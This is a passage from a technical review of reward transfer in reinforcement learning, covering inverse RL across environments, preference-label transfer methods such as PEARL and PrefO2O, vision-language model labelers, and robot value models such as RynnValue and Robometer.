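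Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use geometry to measure how different two environments are. They treat each possible reward as a point in a space. The rewards consistent with the demonstrations of an expert in each environment form a flat surface, whose tilt depends on that environment's dynamics. The true reward lies where the two experts' surfaces meet. If the surfaces cross at a wide angle, small errors in each leave only a small region of possible rewards. If they are nearly parallel, the region is long and thin, and rewards at its far end may be very wrong.

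In many dimensions, two surfaces have several angles between them, known as principal angles. The smallest is always zero, because both surfaces include the direction that adds a constant to the reward. The second smallest, θ, determines how well the reward transfers:

ε = ε̂ / [ ησ sin²(θ/2) ]

Here ε̂ is the most that either expert falls short of optimal under the learned reward, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. An angle θ of 60° multiplies the error by 4/(ησ), and one of 6° by 365/(ησ). The rank condition only requires θ to be above zero.

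The formula is useful for comparing pairs of environments, but the bound is too loose to predict an actual loss. With γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, and the usual model of a random expert, one factor in the bound is e²⁰, or about 485 million.

In a simulated windy grid, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour learned rewards from two experts, one acting in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Stronger winds widened the angle between the two experts' transition dynamics, and the learned rewards transferred better to a south wind and to a grid where the actions had changed places. They used between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each expert, far more than people would normally provide.

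### Working from a single environment

Often all the demonstrations come from one place, such as a test track. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned there still transfers approximately if the target environment is similar enough, meaning that the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics is small. The target environment should therefore be as similar as possible to the demonstration site, although a second demonstration site should be as different as possible from the first.

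Larger changes require an additional assumption. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the average reward in each state under some chosen policy. For example, an analyst might assume that doing nothing always earns zero. Fixing this average selects one reward from all those that fit the expert's behavior. If the assumption is wrong, the selected reward is wrong too, and data from the source environment cannot reveal the error.

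Hao and colleagues compare two ways of using the data. The obvious way is to estimate the reward from the source environment, then treat that estimate as correct while solving the target task, so any error in the estimate carries over into the solution. Their alternative solves the equations for both environments together, which cancels the main effect of that error. Other sampling errors remain, and the source data must cover the situations that matter in the target environment. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory.

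### Choosing where experts should demonstrate

Changing an environment is sometimes much easier than getting another demonstration. A laboratory can add weight to an object in minutes, but each demonstration needs a skilled operator. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses the environment for each new demonstration. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and estimates how much the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to a change in the weights. It then selects the environment where that response would reveal the most about weights that are still uncertain.

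The method starts by trying every environment in turn until its estimate is good enough to guide the choice of environment. After that, the largest loss in any environment available for demonstrations provably falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, regardless of how many environments there are. In other environments, a further error can remain if part of the reward affects behaviour there but not in any available environment. More demonstrations do not reduce this error, so the range of available environments matters as much as the choice among them.

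The table shows the largest loss, multiplied by 100, in 1,000 new random environments after 100 demonstrations. In one set of ten training environments, the environments in every pair differed from each other by a similar amount. In the other set, some environments were near-duplicates and some were unusual.

| How the method used demonstrations | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
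| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Policy copied in one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

In the set of evenly different environments, most of the benefit came from using more than one environment. Choosing which environments to use mattered more in the uneven set, where cycling through them all wasted demonstrations on near-duplicates. With only one environment, a learned reward transferred worse than a copied policy in both sets, so learning a reward did not by itself improve transfer.

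In a separate test with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes actively took 20 demonstrations to match what taking them in turn achieved with 100. The active method often chose mazes with no route to any goal. The simulated expert wandered evenly through these, which showed that no ordinary square was worth more than another. A person might instead search systematically or give up, and the method would then infer the wrong rewards. The tests covered only small environments in which a program could calculate the best policy exactly.

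### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) count the demonstrations a person must give across a series of tasks. The agent should maximise the sum of two rewards, θ + R. It knows R, which is specific to the task, but not θ, which belongs to the person and stays the same in every task. For a self-driving car, R might reward parking in a space, while θ includes courtesy, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

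Both parts assign a score to each state, and the agent knows each task's dynamics. The person's rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the reward of one reference state is set to zero because the rewards are otherwise determined only up to a constant. Values are averages of the per-step rewards, weighted by the discount factor, so they stay on the same scale as the rewards.

If the agent can design its own tasks, it needs very few demonstrations. It builds an environment where the person can either stay in a state forever or move permanently to the reference state. The person stays if the state's hidden reward θ plus the reward R that the agent sets is above zero, so each demonstration shows whether θ is above or below −R. The agent then adjusts R to halve the range of possible values for θ. If θ is 0.3, the person stays when R is 0, leaves when R is −0.5 and stays when R is −0.25, which places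 θ between 0.25 and 0.5.

After seven demonstrations the range is 2/128 wide, so its midpoint is within 0.008 of the truth. In general, reaching an accuracy of ε takes O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations. This bound does not depend on the number of states, because each demonstration here is a complete policy that covers all of them. The person's work does grow with the number of states, and seven demonstrations with 1,000 states require 7,000 decisions.

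Usually the agent can't choose its tasks. In the second version, tasks arrive in any order, and the agent proposes a policy for each one. If the policy falls short of the person's best by more than ε, this counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the right behaviour. Amin and colleagues prove that, with d unknown rewards, the agent makes at most O(d² log(d/ε)) mistakes, however many tasks there are.

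The proof follows the set of rewards that could still be right. The agent keeps them inside an ellipsoid, an oval shape in d dimensions, and plans as if the centre c were the true reward. Write x for the discounted share of time that its policy spends in each state, and x* for the same shares under the person's policy. After a mistake, the agent knows two things:

(θ + R)·(x* − x) > ε

(c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0

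The first line holds because the person's policy was better by more than ε. The second holds because the agent chose the best policy for c. Subtracting the second from the first removes R:

(θ − c)·(x* − x) > ε

This places the true reward on one side of a flat cut through the centre of the ellipsoid. The agent discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. By a standard result, the new ellipsoid has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the volume of the old one. With two unknown rewards, each mistake reduces the area by at least 15%.

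The ellipsoid cannot shrink forever. Any reward that the agent discards differs from the true one by more than ε/2 in at least one state, so a small region around the truth always survives. Comparing its volume with that of the first ellipsoid limits the number of mistakes to

2d(d+1) · log(4√d / ε)

For the corridor, with four unknown rewards and ε = 0.1, the limit is 175. That is a lot for five cells, but it covers the worst possible sequence of tasks. With ten unknown rewards, the limit rises to 1,065. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is the number of features rather than the number of unknown rewards.

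No algorithm can avoid mistakes entirely. Amin and colleagues describe an opponent who asks about one state at a time and always sets R so that the agent has an even chance of being wrong. Against this opponent, any agent makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d log(1/ε).

The limit applies to mistakes and demonstrations, but the person must also check every policy the agent proposes. If the agent makes 20 mistakes over 1,000 tasks, the person gives 20 demonstrations and makes 1,000 checks. Amin and colleagues consider this reasonable because each check needs only a yes or no, and because a shortfall that nobody notices arguably should not count as a mistake. The second reason is weaker when a fault is rare but serious. The checks can stop once the agent has identified θ, but an agent that doesn't choose its tasks may never reach that point. For example, if it keeps getting the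 same easy task, it learns nothing about the others.

A more realistic version replaces complete policies with single runs. The person watches the agent act, steps in when an action is worse than the best one by more than ε, and demonstrates from that state, since a run from the start might never reach it. One run is a noisy sample of a policy, so the agent collects a batch of corrections before each update. In the five-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, a batch contains about 30 corrections of 48 steps each. The limit on mistakes also grows by a factor of roughly 1/ε², or 100 here.

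All these limits assume that the person demonstrates the best behaviour. A single poor demonstration can make the agent discard the true reward, and the algorithm has no step for recovering it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, as well as Villin and colleagues, extend their own results to imperfect experts, with an additional error that depends on how far the expert falls short.

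## Carrying preference labels from old tasks to new ones

Comparing two clips takes less skill than demonstrating a task in several environments. Researchers have tried two ways of reusing old comparisons for a new task. Few-shot transfer pretrains a reward model on labels from old tasks, so it needs only a few new ones. Zero-shot transfer matches clips from the new task with clips from an old one and copies the old labels across, so the new task needs no human labels. Both have greatly reduced the number of labels needed in experiments, but the size of the reduction depends on which labels the researchers count.

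### Pretraining a reward model to adapt quickly

Hejna and Sadigh start with labels from several old tasks that share the same states and actions. They could have fitted one reward model to all of them, but opening a drawer and closing a window call for different movements, and a model that fits both on average may suit neither. They instead use model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a method from 2017 that looks for starting weights from which a small update is enough to fit any one of the tasks. Write ψ for the weights, Dᵢ for the labels from old task i, and L for the loss under the Bradley–Terry formula. Each training step is

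ψ ← ψ − β∇ Σᵢ L( ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), Dᵢ )

The term in brackets, ψ − α∇L(ψ, Dᵢ), is a trial update towards task i. The outer step changes the starting weights so that the trial updates fit better. The numbers α and β set the sizes of the two steps. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, treating each user as a separate task.

On the new task, the agent trains on the reward model's scores, and at regular intervals a person judges which clip is better in a few pairs. Software picks the pairs on which three versions of the reward model disagree most. If they put the chance that clip A is better at 10%, 50% and 90%, the person's answer will help to show which version is right. If all three put it at 50%, the clips may be equally good. After each round of answers, the software resets the reward model to its pretrained weights and adapts it again with every label collected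 so far on the new task.

Hejna and Sadigh pretrained on 10 tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and tested on six others. They limited the number of labels to a twentieth of what PEBBLE had originally used.

| New task | Scripted labels | Human labels in a separate test |
|---|---|---|
| Window Close | 200 | 64 |
| Door Close | 200 | 100 |
| Door Unlock | 500 | – |
| Button Press | 500 | – |
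| Drawer Open | 1,000 | – |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | – |

With the scripted labels, the method eventually matched an agent trained on the true reward on every task except Button Press. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few labels. Halving the number of labels again made little difference on Window Close, Door Unlock and Sweep Into.

Resetting the weights contributed to this success. A simpler version, which kept updating the same pretrained weights without a reset, generally beat PEBBLE on the arm tasks but fell short of the full method. It did almost as well as the full method when a simulated running robot had to learn a new speed.

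The tests with people were much smaller. The pairs that best separated the three reward models often looked identical to a person, so Hejna and Sadigh let people skip questions and chose more of the pairs at random. One expert user then used 64 comparisons to teach the arm to close a window, a task on which PEBBLE failed completely. But PEBBLE made progress on Door Close. Hejna and Sadigh think this is because slamming the arm into the door is enough to close it, while the pretrained reward model encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. Old labels can therefore hinder an agent when the new task has an easier solution.

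Four users, all familiar with robot learning, each gave 48 comparisons per policy on a simpler reaching task. The few-shot method beat PEBBLE for all four, but its results began to decline when fewer than 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward.

Hejna and Sadigh also tested a real Franka arm, using policies trained in simulation with scripted labels. With their method, the arm stopped an average of 6.1 and 5.6 cm from the target on two reaching goals, compared with 10.5 and 12.9 cm for PEBBLE. When it pushed a block to two goals, the average errors were 18.8 and 5.6 cm, compared with 28.0 and 17.3 cm. None of these averages met the researchers' thresholds for success, which were 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing.

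The 20-fold reduction in labels does not count those used for pretraining. Hejna and Sadigh pretrained on 25 variations of each of the 10 old tasks, with 6,000 labelled pairs per variation, or 1.5 million labels in all. A program computed these labels from the known rewards. At three to five seconds per label, people would need between 1,250 and 2,080 hours to supply them, while the saving across the six new tasks was about 93,000 labels. Hejna and Sadigh suggest, but did not test, a way to reduce this work when the old tasks have a trained policy but no written reward. For each old task, software could label clips of that task's own policy as preferred to clips of policies trained for other tasks.

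### Matching clips by optimal transport

Zero-shot transfer requires matching each new clip to the old clips it corresponds to. The usual method is optimal transport, which *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) compares to reshaping one pile of sand into another with as little work as possible.

Suppose clips A, B and C come from a drawer-opening task. In A the arm waves about, in B it reaches the handle, and in C it opens the drawer. Clips X, Y and Z come from a window-opening task that nobody has labelled. Give each clip four units of weight. A transport plan is a table of how much weight each old clip sends to each new one, and every row and column must add up to four:

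| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A person has already preferred B to A, C to B and C to A. Each of these labels counts as votes in the choice between X and Z. The label "C is better than A" counts as 3 × 3 = 9 votes for Z, because three units move from A to X and three from C to Z. The other two labels count as three votes each for Z, so Z wins by 15 votes to none. Between X and Y, Y wins by 10 votes to 1.

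Ordinary optimal transport chooses the plan that moves the weight over the shortest total distance. That requires a distance between a drawer clip and a window clip, which may be meaningless if the two tasks describe their states differently. Gromov–Wasserstein transport uses only distances within each task. Writing T for the plan, with each entry as a share of the total weight, it minimises

Σ [ d(i, i′) − d(j, j′) ]² · T(i, j) · T(i′, j′)

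where i and i′ are old clips, j and j′ are new clips, and the sum covers every combination. If the plan matches A with X and C with Z, then A and C should be about as far apart as X and Z.

Zhu and colleagues use three states in a line to show how this kind of transport can recognise a shared structure without comparing the states directly. Suppose the distance between clips A and B is 1, between B and C is 2, and between A and C is 3, and that clips X, Y and Z have the same spacing. Matching the clips in order makes all the distances agree. Matching them in reverse twice pairs a distance of 1 with a distance of 2, so the method rejects that matching. But if B is halfway between A and C, and Y is halfway between X and Z, the distances agree in either order, so distances alone cannot show which end is the success.

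### PEARL

*PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses Gromov–Wasserstein transport to carry preference labels between simulated robot tasks. It adds up the votes for each new pair, rescales the totals to between 0 and 1, and rounds each one to a label. Because some labels will be wrong, the reward model learns a variance as well as a best estimate for each reward, which makes it less sensitive to individual errors.

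The source data had only four clips per task. On Meta-World, two came from a good policy and two from a random one. The table shows the percentage of transferred labels that agreed with the true reward.

| New task | Labels from Button Press | Labels from Faucet Close |
|---|---|---|
| Window Open | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| Door Close | 78.0 | 72.0 |
| Drawer Open | 76.6 | 77.0 |
| Sweep Into | 69.5 | 68.4 |

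Two further transfers, from a task of fitting a nut onto a rod, reached 70.0% and 63.2%. The average over all ten was 74.9%.

Accuracy depended much more on the new task than on the old one. This suggests that the labels mainly conveyed general lessons, such as that purposeful movement is better than random movement, and little about buttons or faucets. Liu and colleagues tried using 8 or 16 source clips instead of 4 in two transfers, and accuracy did not change, so it seems to have been limited by the matching rather than by the number of old labels.

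The method sorts the new clips into two groups by similarity and takes two from each group, which gives the matching little information. If the groups are equally spread out, the distances don't show which group contains the good clips. Random clips may vary more than successful ones, and the matching would have to rely on a difference like that to tell the groups apart.

Even so, agents trained on the transferred labels succeeded 78.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for a standard method given 100 to 1,000 scripted labels per new task. Without the learned variance, success fell to 71.2%. On the Meta-World tasks, a simpler method that copied labels according to the similarity between old and new clips succeeded 38.1% of the time, compared with 84.0% for PEARL.

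On Meta-World, however, the unlabelled clips came from earlier PEBBLE runs that had used between 2,000 and 8,000 scripted labels on the same new task. PEARL did not use those labels, but it used recordings of an agent learning from them. A robot that begins with random movements would produce few successful clips to match with those from the old task. The experiment therefore shows that labels can transfer once varied behaviour is available, a weaker result than learning a task with no labels at all.

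PEARL also needs both tasks to have the same actions. Its labels were generally less accurate when the two tasks were less alike, and Liu and colleagues report that it does worse between tasks as different as simulated walking and running.

### PrefO2O

PrefO2O (Wang et al., October 2026) compares the clips in a learned space instead of by their raw states and actions. A trajectory encoder turns each clip into a short list of numbers. The encoder has a separate input layer for each task, so robots with different joints can share the rest of the network. Subtracting one clip's list from the other's gives a description of how the two differ, for example that one approaches the object more directly. This description contains less information about which task the clips came from than the original lists do.

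A second network compresses this difference into a point in a "latent preference space" and learns to rebuild the difference from the point. Training pushes the points for every source task towards the same average and spread, while making it possible to predict from each point which clip the person preferred. A reward model trains on the clip encodings at the same time.

When the new task begins, the encoder and the reward model keep learning, but the second network stays frozen so that the old comparisons remain fixed reference points. Gromov–Wasserstein transport then matches new pairs of clips with old pairs, whereas PEARL matches single clips. Each new pair gets the label with the most weight among the old pairs matched to it.

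A confidence weight decides how much each transferred label affects the reward model:

weight = (share of the vote for the winning label) × exp( −e/ē )

Here e is the frozen network's error in rebuilding the new pair, and ē is its average error on the source pairs. If the winning label has 80% of the vote and the error is average, the weight is 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.29. If the error is three times the average, the weight falls to 0.04, so a pair unlike anything in the source tasks has almost no influence.

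The method must still distinguish a pair of clips from the same pair in reverse order. Swapping the two clips in every new pair should reverse every label. But if the swap only mirrors each point in the learned space, the distances between points stay the same, and so do the labels. The method therefore works only if the learned space treats the two orders differently. The accuracy that Wang and colleagues report implies that it does.

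People gave 100 labels for each source task and none for the new one. The Meta-World tests used three source tasks, so they required 300 labels, or 15 to 25 minutes of work. PrefO2O outperformed PEARL and the other transfer methods on all eight simulated tasks, and it matched or exceeded agents trained on scripted labels from the true reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the pretrained encoder and reward model, which provide a head start that an agent learning from scratch lacks even with perfect labels.

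In Wang and colleagues' bar chart of label accuracy, PrefO2O came first on all three groups of tasks. When the source labels came from a different robot, PrefO2O's task performance, as distinct from its label accuracy, fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. They also report that label accuracy collapsed for PEARL and for a baseline that asks a vision-language model to label the clips. PEARL's collapse makes sense because it compares raw states and actions, which differ between robots. But the vision-language model labels clips of the new task without using source labels, so changing the source robot should not affect it. The comparison between robots deserves some caution until someone explains that drop.

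To find out which parts mattered, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time on four tasks:

- Matching raw clips instead of points in the learned space caused the most consistent loss, with slower learning and lower final performance.
- Removing the second network, or training the networks separately, did less damage but still lowered the results.
- Starting with an untrained reward model mainly slowed early learning, and on several tasks the agent later caught up.
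- Removing the confidence weights hardly mattered on the easier tasks. It mattered more for stacking cubes and for walking, where the source tasks contained few examples of the decisive behaviour.

A single source task was sometimes nearly as good as several, but the result depended on which one the researchers chose.

Wang and colleagues also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real Kinova arm. PrefO2O stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10, while PEARL succeeded in 2 and 1 of 10, respectively. Each method had only ten trials per task, but the combined difference of 13 successes in 20 against 3 in 20 is unlikely to be due to chance.

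### How many source labels few-shot transfer needs

Wang and colleagues also tested Hejna and Sadigh's method, using the same source tasks with 100 labels each and 100 human labels on the new task. It did poorly throughout. Wang and colleagues blame the small amount of source data. In one place they say the original experiment used thousands of labels for each of about 10 source tasks, and in another they say it used roughly ten thousand labels in total. Hejna and Sadigh's appendix gives 150,000 per task and 1.5 million in total, a figure Liu and colleagues also quote.

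With three source tasks, the method therefore had 300 source labels, one five-thousandth of the 1.5 million that Hejna and Sadigh had used. It also had only three source reward functions, compared with their 250, and 100 labels on the new task, compared with their 500 for Button Press and 2,500 for Sweep Into. The poor result does not contradict theirs, and neither paper shows how many source labels between 300 and 1.5 million the method needs to work.

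The choice between the two methods depends on where the old labels come from. The few-shot method is practical if programs can calculate the rewards of many old tasks, because generating 1.5 million labels then takes computing time but no human work. If people must provide every source label, that method is impractical, and PrefO2O has the better evidence.

### Spreading a few new labels

Avoiding the last few labels on a new task saves little time. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that transfer between tasks leaves too much uncertainty about the new one. Their method, VOTP, starts with 5 or 10 labels on the new task and spreads them to thousands of unlabelled pairs from the same task. A network trained on videos of everyday human activity encodes the clips, and ordinary optimal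 transport then matches labelled clips with unlabelled ones. VOTP counts votes as in the table of A, B and C, except that it subtracts the votes against from the votes for and discards pairs with a small margin.

Because the old and new clips come from the same task, VOTP can measure the distance between them directly and easily distinguish an order from its reverse. On four simulated Meta-World tasks with 10 scripted labels each, it succeeded 67.6% of the time, compared with 31.0% for the same learning method using only the 10 labels and 80.1% when scripted labels replaced all the spread ones. On a real arm, a person gave 5 labels for lifting a banana and 10 for opening a drawer. VOTP lifted the banana in 8 of 10 attempts and opened the drawer in 7 of 10, compared with 5 of 10 on each task without spreading the labels.

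Ten comparisons take less than a minute, so a zero-shot method can save at most that minute of labeling compared with VOTP. Most of the effort goes into collecting data. VOTP learns from existing recordings, and for the real arm somebody had to collect 50 demonstrations per task by remote control, half of them successful. PrefO2O instead collects its own clips as the agent trains. Wang and colleagues mention VOTP but did not include it in their comparison.

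### Labels from vision-language models

A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, can also label clips given a description of the task. This requires no source labels, so it is a natural baseline for any transfer method. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o for their version, which OpenAI released in 2024, and a newer model might label more accurately.

The evidence on such labels is mixed. In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) used a model that scores how closely each image matches a sentence such as "open a door". Its labels alone failed on all five of their simulated tasks. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) had a larger model compare clips, and the resulting policies succeeded on two simple tasks with a real robot. *PRIMT* (2025) compared such labels with those of human experts and found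 that the model's labels were generally less accurate when the two clips looked more alike, which is often when a label is most useful.

Small models can also have a strong bias towards one position. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), at least 80% of the labels on four Meta-World tasks favoured the second image. Accuracy was above chance on most tasks but close to it on some. Showing each pair in both orders and keeping only consistent answers could filter out this bias. The researchers instead limited the damage by using the learned scores only as a shaping potential. Even with poor labels, their agents did no worse than agents trained only on the reward for finishing the task. A baseline that used the model's labels without potential-based shaping fell below that level.

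Ghosh and colleagues combine labels from a model with labels from people. Their software accepts a model's label when it matches the reward model's prediction, reverses it when the two differ very strongly, and sends some of the cases in between to a person. With 1,000 human labels per task, this method matched or beat PEBBLE with 2,000.

### When the new task reverses an old preference

Suppose the old task is to close a window and the new one is to open it. A zero-shot method receives the same old labels and unlabelled clips whether the person now wants the window closed or opened, so it produces the same new labels in both cases. If 80% of them are right for closing the window, only 20% are right for opening it. Better matching cannot solve this, because neither the old labels nor the clips contain the new goal. PEARL and PrefO2O have not been tested on this problem, since none of their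 Meta-World transfers required a robot to undo what it had learned to do with the same object.

The clips can reveal the goal if they come from an agent that has already learned it, as PEARL's did. PrefO2O's agent collects its own clips while following the transferred reward. If that reward wrongly favours closing the window, the agent will mostly produce clips of closing it. The resulting labels would be wrong, but their confidence weights would still be high because clips of a familiar window are easy to rebuild and match the old comparisons well.

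The earlier test with 50 human comparisons would detect a complete reversal of the labels. Even 20 comparisons are enough, about 99% of the time, to distinguish labels that are 75% right from labels that are 75% wrong.

But reversing every label would usually be a mistake, because people's preferences about how a robot moves stay the same. Wang and colleagues found that the direction separating better clips from worse ones in their learned space corresponds most strongly to progress towards the object, then to a direct path, and more weakly to smooth motion. All three are as desirable for opening a window as for closing it. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, only the weight on the window's final position changes sign. The useful new comparisons are therefore pairs of clips in which the robot moves equally well but leaves the window in different positions.

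Few-shot adaptation can learn such a change from new labels, but it may damage the rest of the reward model. *FLoRA* (2025) found that existing ways of adapting a robot's reward model to a small set of new preferences severely degraded the original reward. Its method freezes the old weights and learns a small addition to them, often from fewer than 100 human labels. It was designed to change a robot's style while the robot still performed the original task, so a reversed goal would be a harder test.

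A written description can supply the new goal. Ghosh and colleagues first adapted their vision-language model to the task of closing a window, then reused it for opening the window by giving it a new task description. With 500 labels, the agent performed as well as PEBBLE did with 2,000. Their method needed only 1,000 labels without any transfer, so reusing the adapted model accounts for only the reduction from 1,000 to 500.

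## Using a robot value model trained on many tasks

A written instruction can change a reward model's goal, as when Ghosh and colleagues reused a window-closing model to reward opening the window. Robotics researchers have since extended this idea by training a single model on video of many thousands of tasks. For a new task, a person writes an instruction such as "put the bread in the basket", and the model scores video of the robot's attempts. If the scores are accurate enough, nobody has to supply demonstrations or comparisons to define the new reward.

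VIP (2022), an early method, trained a network to represent images so that the distance to a picture of the goal could serve as a value. Later methods such as VLM-RM (2024) took a goal written in words and used a general vision-language model to measure how well an image matched it. By 2026, researchers were training vision-language models on large collections of robot recordings, often including failed attempts. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods of this general kind and tests 27 evaluators on a new benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K.

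### What the score means

Researchers call the output of all these models a reward or a value, but the numbers mean different things. Suppose a robot has to put two cans in a box, at about six seconds per can. It puts one in, then knocks it back out. The table shows how five kinds of score should change.

| Score | What it estimates | One can in the box | After knocking it out |
|---|---|---|---|
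| Success | Whether the task is done | No | No |
| Progress | How much of the task is done | 50% | 0% |
| Preference | Which of two situations is better | Preferred | Not preferred |
| Time to completion | Seconds left | 6 | 12 |
| Expected return | Here, the chance of finishing eventually | 90% | 85% |

A score that barely changes after a setback may be correct if it estimates expected return for a robot that usually recovers. Expected return also depends on the robot's policy, and time to completion depends on its speed. A preference score is meaningful only as a ranking.

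Time to completion is closely related to the value functions in earlier sections. If the reward is −1 per second with no discounting, V is minus the number of seconds left.

### Learning from timestamps

RynnValue predicts time to completion. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnValue*, chose this target because software can calculate it from a recording's timestamps:

label = max(0, completion time − frame time)

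If a robot finishes a task after 12 seconds, the frame at 5 seconds gets a label of 7, and every frame from 12 seconds onward gets 0. The completion time is normally the end of the clip, but the software trims recordings from datasets where they often continue after the task is done. It also splits long recordings into subtasks where the dataset already marks them.

The training data came from ten sources and included recordings of real and simulated robots and first-person video of people using their hands. The 1.67 million recordings yielded 3.09 million clips totaling more than 7,000 hours. Nobody had to compare clips or grade progress, although people had already spent a great deal of time making many of the recordings for other purposes.

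In one experiment, Huang and colleagues compared adding tasks with adding recordings of the same tasks, keeping the total number of recordings similar. Adding tasks kept reducing the error on unseen tasks, while adding recordings of the same tasks stopped helping almost immediately. For a team collecting source data for later transfer, this favours recording many tasks a few times each.

The model takes an instruction and eight frames as input. It predicts the time left at each frame and the time between neighbouring frames, which is negative if the second frame comes from earlier in the recording. It also learns to describe the video, judge whether it matches the instruction, and judge whether the task succeeded.

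### Blocking shortcuts

If the frames always arrive in order and evenly spaced, the time left falls in equal steps, so a model can predict timestamps largely from a frame's position rather than from what the frame shows. A model that did this would keep predicting progress after the robot dropped the object.

Huang and colleagues therefore choose frames at irregular intervals and often shuffle them during training. They also block the connections that would let the model predict one frame's value using its predictions for others, so it cannot simply continue a curve. In 10% of the training examples, they replace the instruction with one from another recording, to teach the model to recognise when a video doesn't match its instruction.

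They measured the effect of these choices using a test set of 976 attempts that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues collected for *ROBOMETER* (2026), a project on a rival model. The measure, Kendall's τa, is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly, where each pair is two attempts at the same task. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. If there are no ties, a score of 0.704 means about 85% of pairs are in the right order.

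| Version of RynnValue | Ranking score (τa) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.704 |
| No training on descriptions and judgments in words | 0.622 |
| Predictions can draw on each other during training | 0.611 |
| No estimates of the time between frames | 0.578 |
| Evenly spaced frames | 0.207 |
| No shuffling | 0.159 |

Without shuffling or irregular spacing, the ranking score fell by more than two thirds, even though the model had the same 7,000 hours of data.

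### From seconds to a reward

To turn the predictions into a reward, Huang and colleagues use potential-based shaping. The potential is Φ = −v, where v is the predicted number of seconds left, and the policy trains on

r′ = −1 + 0.1 × [ γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) ]

The reward of −1 per step becomes 0 on the step that completes the task. In the online experiments, where the robot learns from new attempts, each decision lasts one second and γ for the shaping term is about 0.99. If the predicted time falls from 12 seconds to 11, the extra reward is 0.1 × (12 − 10.89) = 0.11, and the total is −0.89. If the robot then drops the object and the prediction rises from 11 seconds to 15, the extra reward is −0.385 and the total is −1.385. The robot gets this feedback immediately instead of only at the end of the attempt.

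The online version sets the potential to zero at the end of an attempt, as the shaping guarantee requires. Because the potential is negative everywhere else, an attempt that fails when the model still predicts 20 seconds remaining gets a bonus of 2 on its last step. This could mislead a policy early in training, like the bonus for stepping into lava in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid.

### RynnValue on real robots

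Huang and colleagues tested the reward on four tasks with a two-armed Franka robot. None of the tasks, their objects or the workspace appeared in RynnValue's training data. For online learning, they froze the robot's original policy and trained a small second policy to steer it. Each task took 60 practice attempts and about an hour and a half of training. The table shows success over 20 trials per task with three rewards: the human success label alone, the label with shaping from Robometer, and the label with shaping from RynnValue.

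| Task | RynnValue | Robometer | Success label alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put bread in a basket | 45% | 35% | 40% |
| Move a steak with a spatula | 75% | 45% | 45% |
| Put a box in a drawer | 70% | 65% | 40% |
| Move a box with two arms | 100% | 65% | 70% |
| Average | 72.5% | 52.5% | 48.8% |

After training, the success rate was 72.5% with RynnValue's reward and 52.5% with Robometer's. The paper's summary describes this as RynnValue raising success from 52.5% to 72.5%, but 52.5% is not the success rate before training. Only the drawer task used the same starting positions before and after training, and its success rate rose from 50% to 70% with RynnValue and to 65% with Robometer.

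Over 80 trials, RynnValue's reward led to 58 successes and Robometer's to 42. Luck in the trials alone would rarely produce a gap that large, though luck in training could also have contributed. Some of RynnValue's advantage may also come from stronger shaping rather than better predictions. Robometer's score runs from 0 to 1 and the researchers didn't rescale it, so the extra rewards for advancing from start to finish add up to about 1, as much as the penalty for a single step. On a task that takes 20 seconds, RynnValue's add up to about 2. Huang and colleagues report no test with other shaping strengths.

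RynnValue had a similar lead when policies learned from existing recordings without further practice. Average success was 82.5% with RynnValue, 63.8% with Robometer and 22.5% with the success label alone. These policies learned from about 100 successful demonstrations per task and 12 failures across all four tasks.

People still did much of the work in these trials. An operator reset the scene after every practice attempt and recorded whether it had succeeded. Labeling 60 attempts at three to five seconds each takes three to five minutes, far less than the demonstrations and resets. RynnValue replaced the detailed feedback people might have given during an attempt, but not the success label at the end.

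### How Robometer, RoboReward and SeeQ differ

Robometer can make that final judgment too. It estimates progress and success for every frame and can compare two attempts. Its progress labels are like RynnValue's, but give the fraction of the recording that has passed instead of the seconds left. A frame halfway through a successful demonstration is labelled 50%, whether the task takes ten seconds or ten minutes.

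Failed attempts have no obvious progress labels, so Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues use them in comparisons. Software pairs a failed attempt with a successful one, a video of the right task with a video of the wrong one, or a normal clip with a partly rewound copy. How each pair is made determines its label, so labeling requires no further human judgment. However, the method relies on the original datasets to record which attempts failed, and some of those datasets include human scores for partial success.

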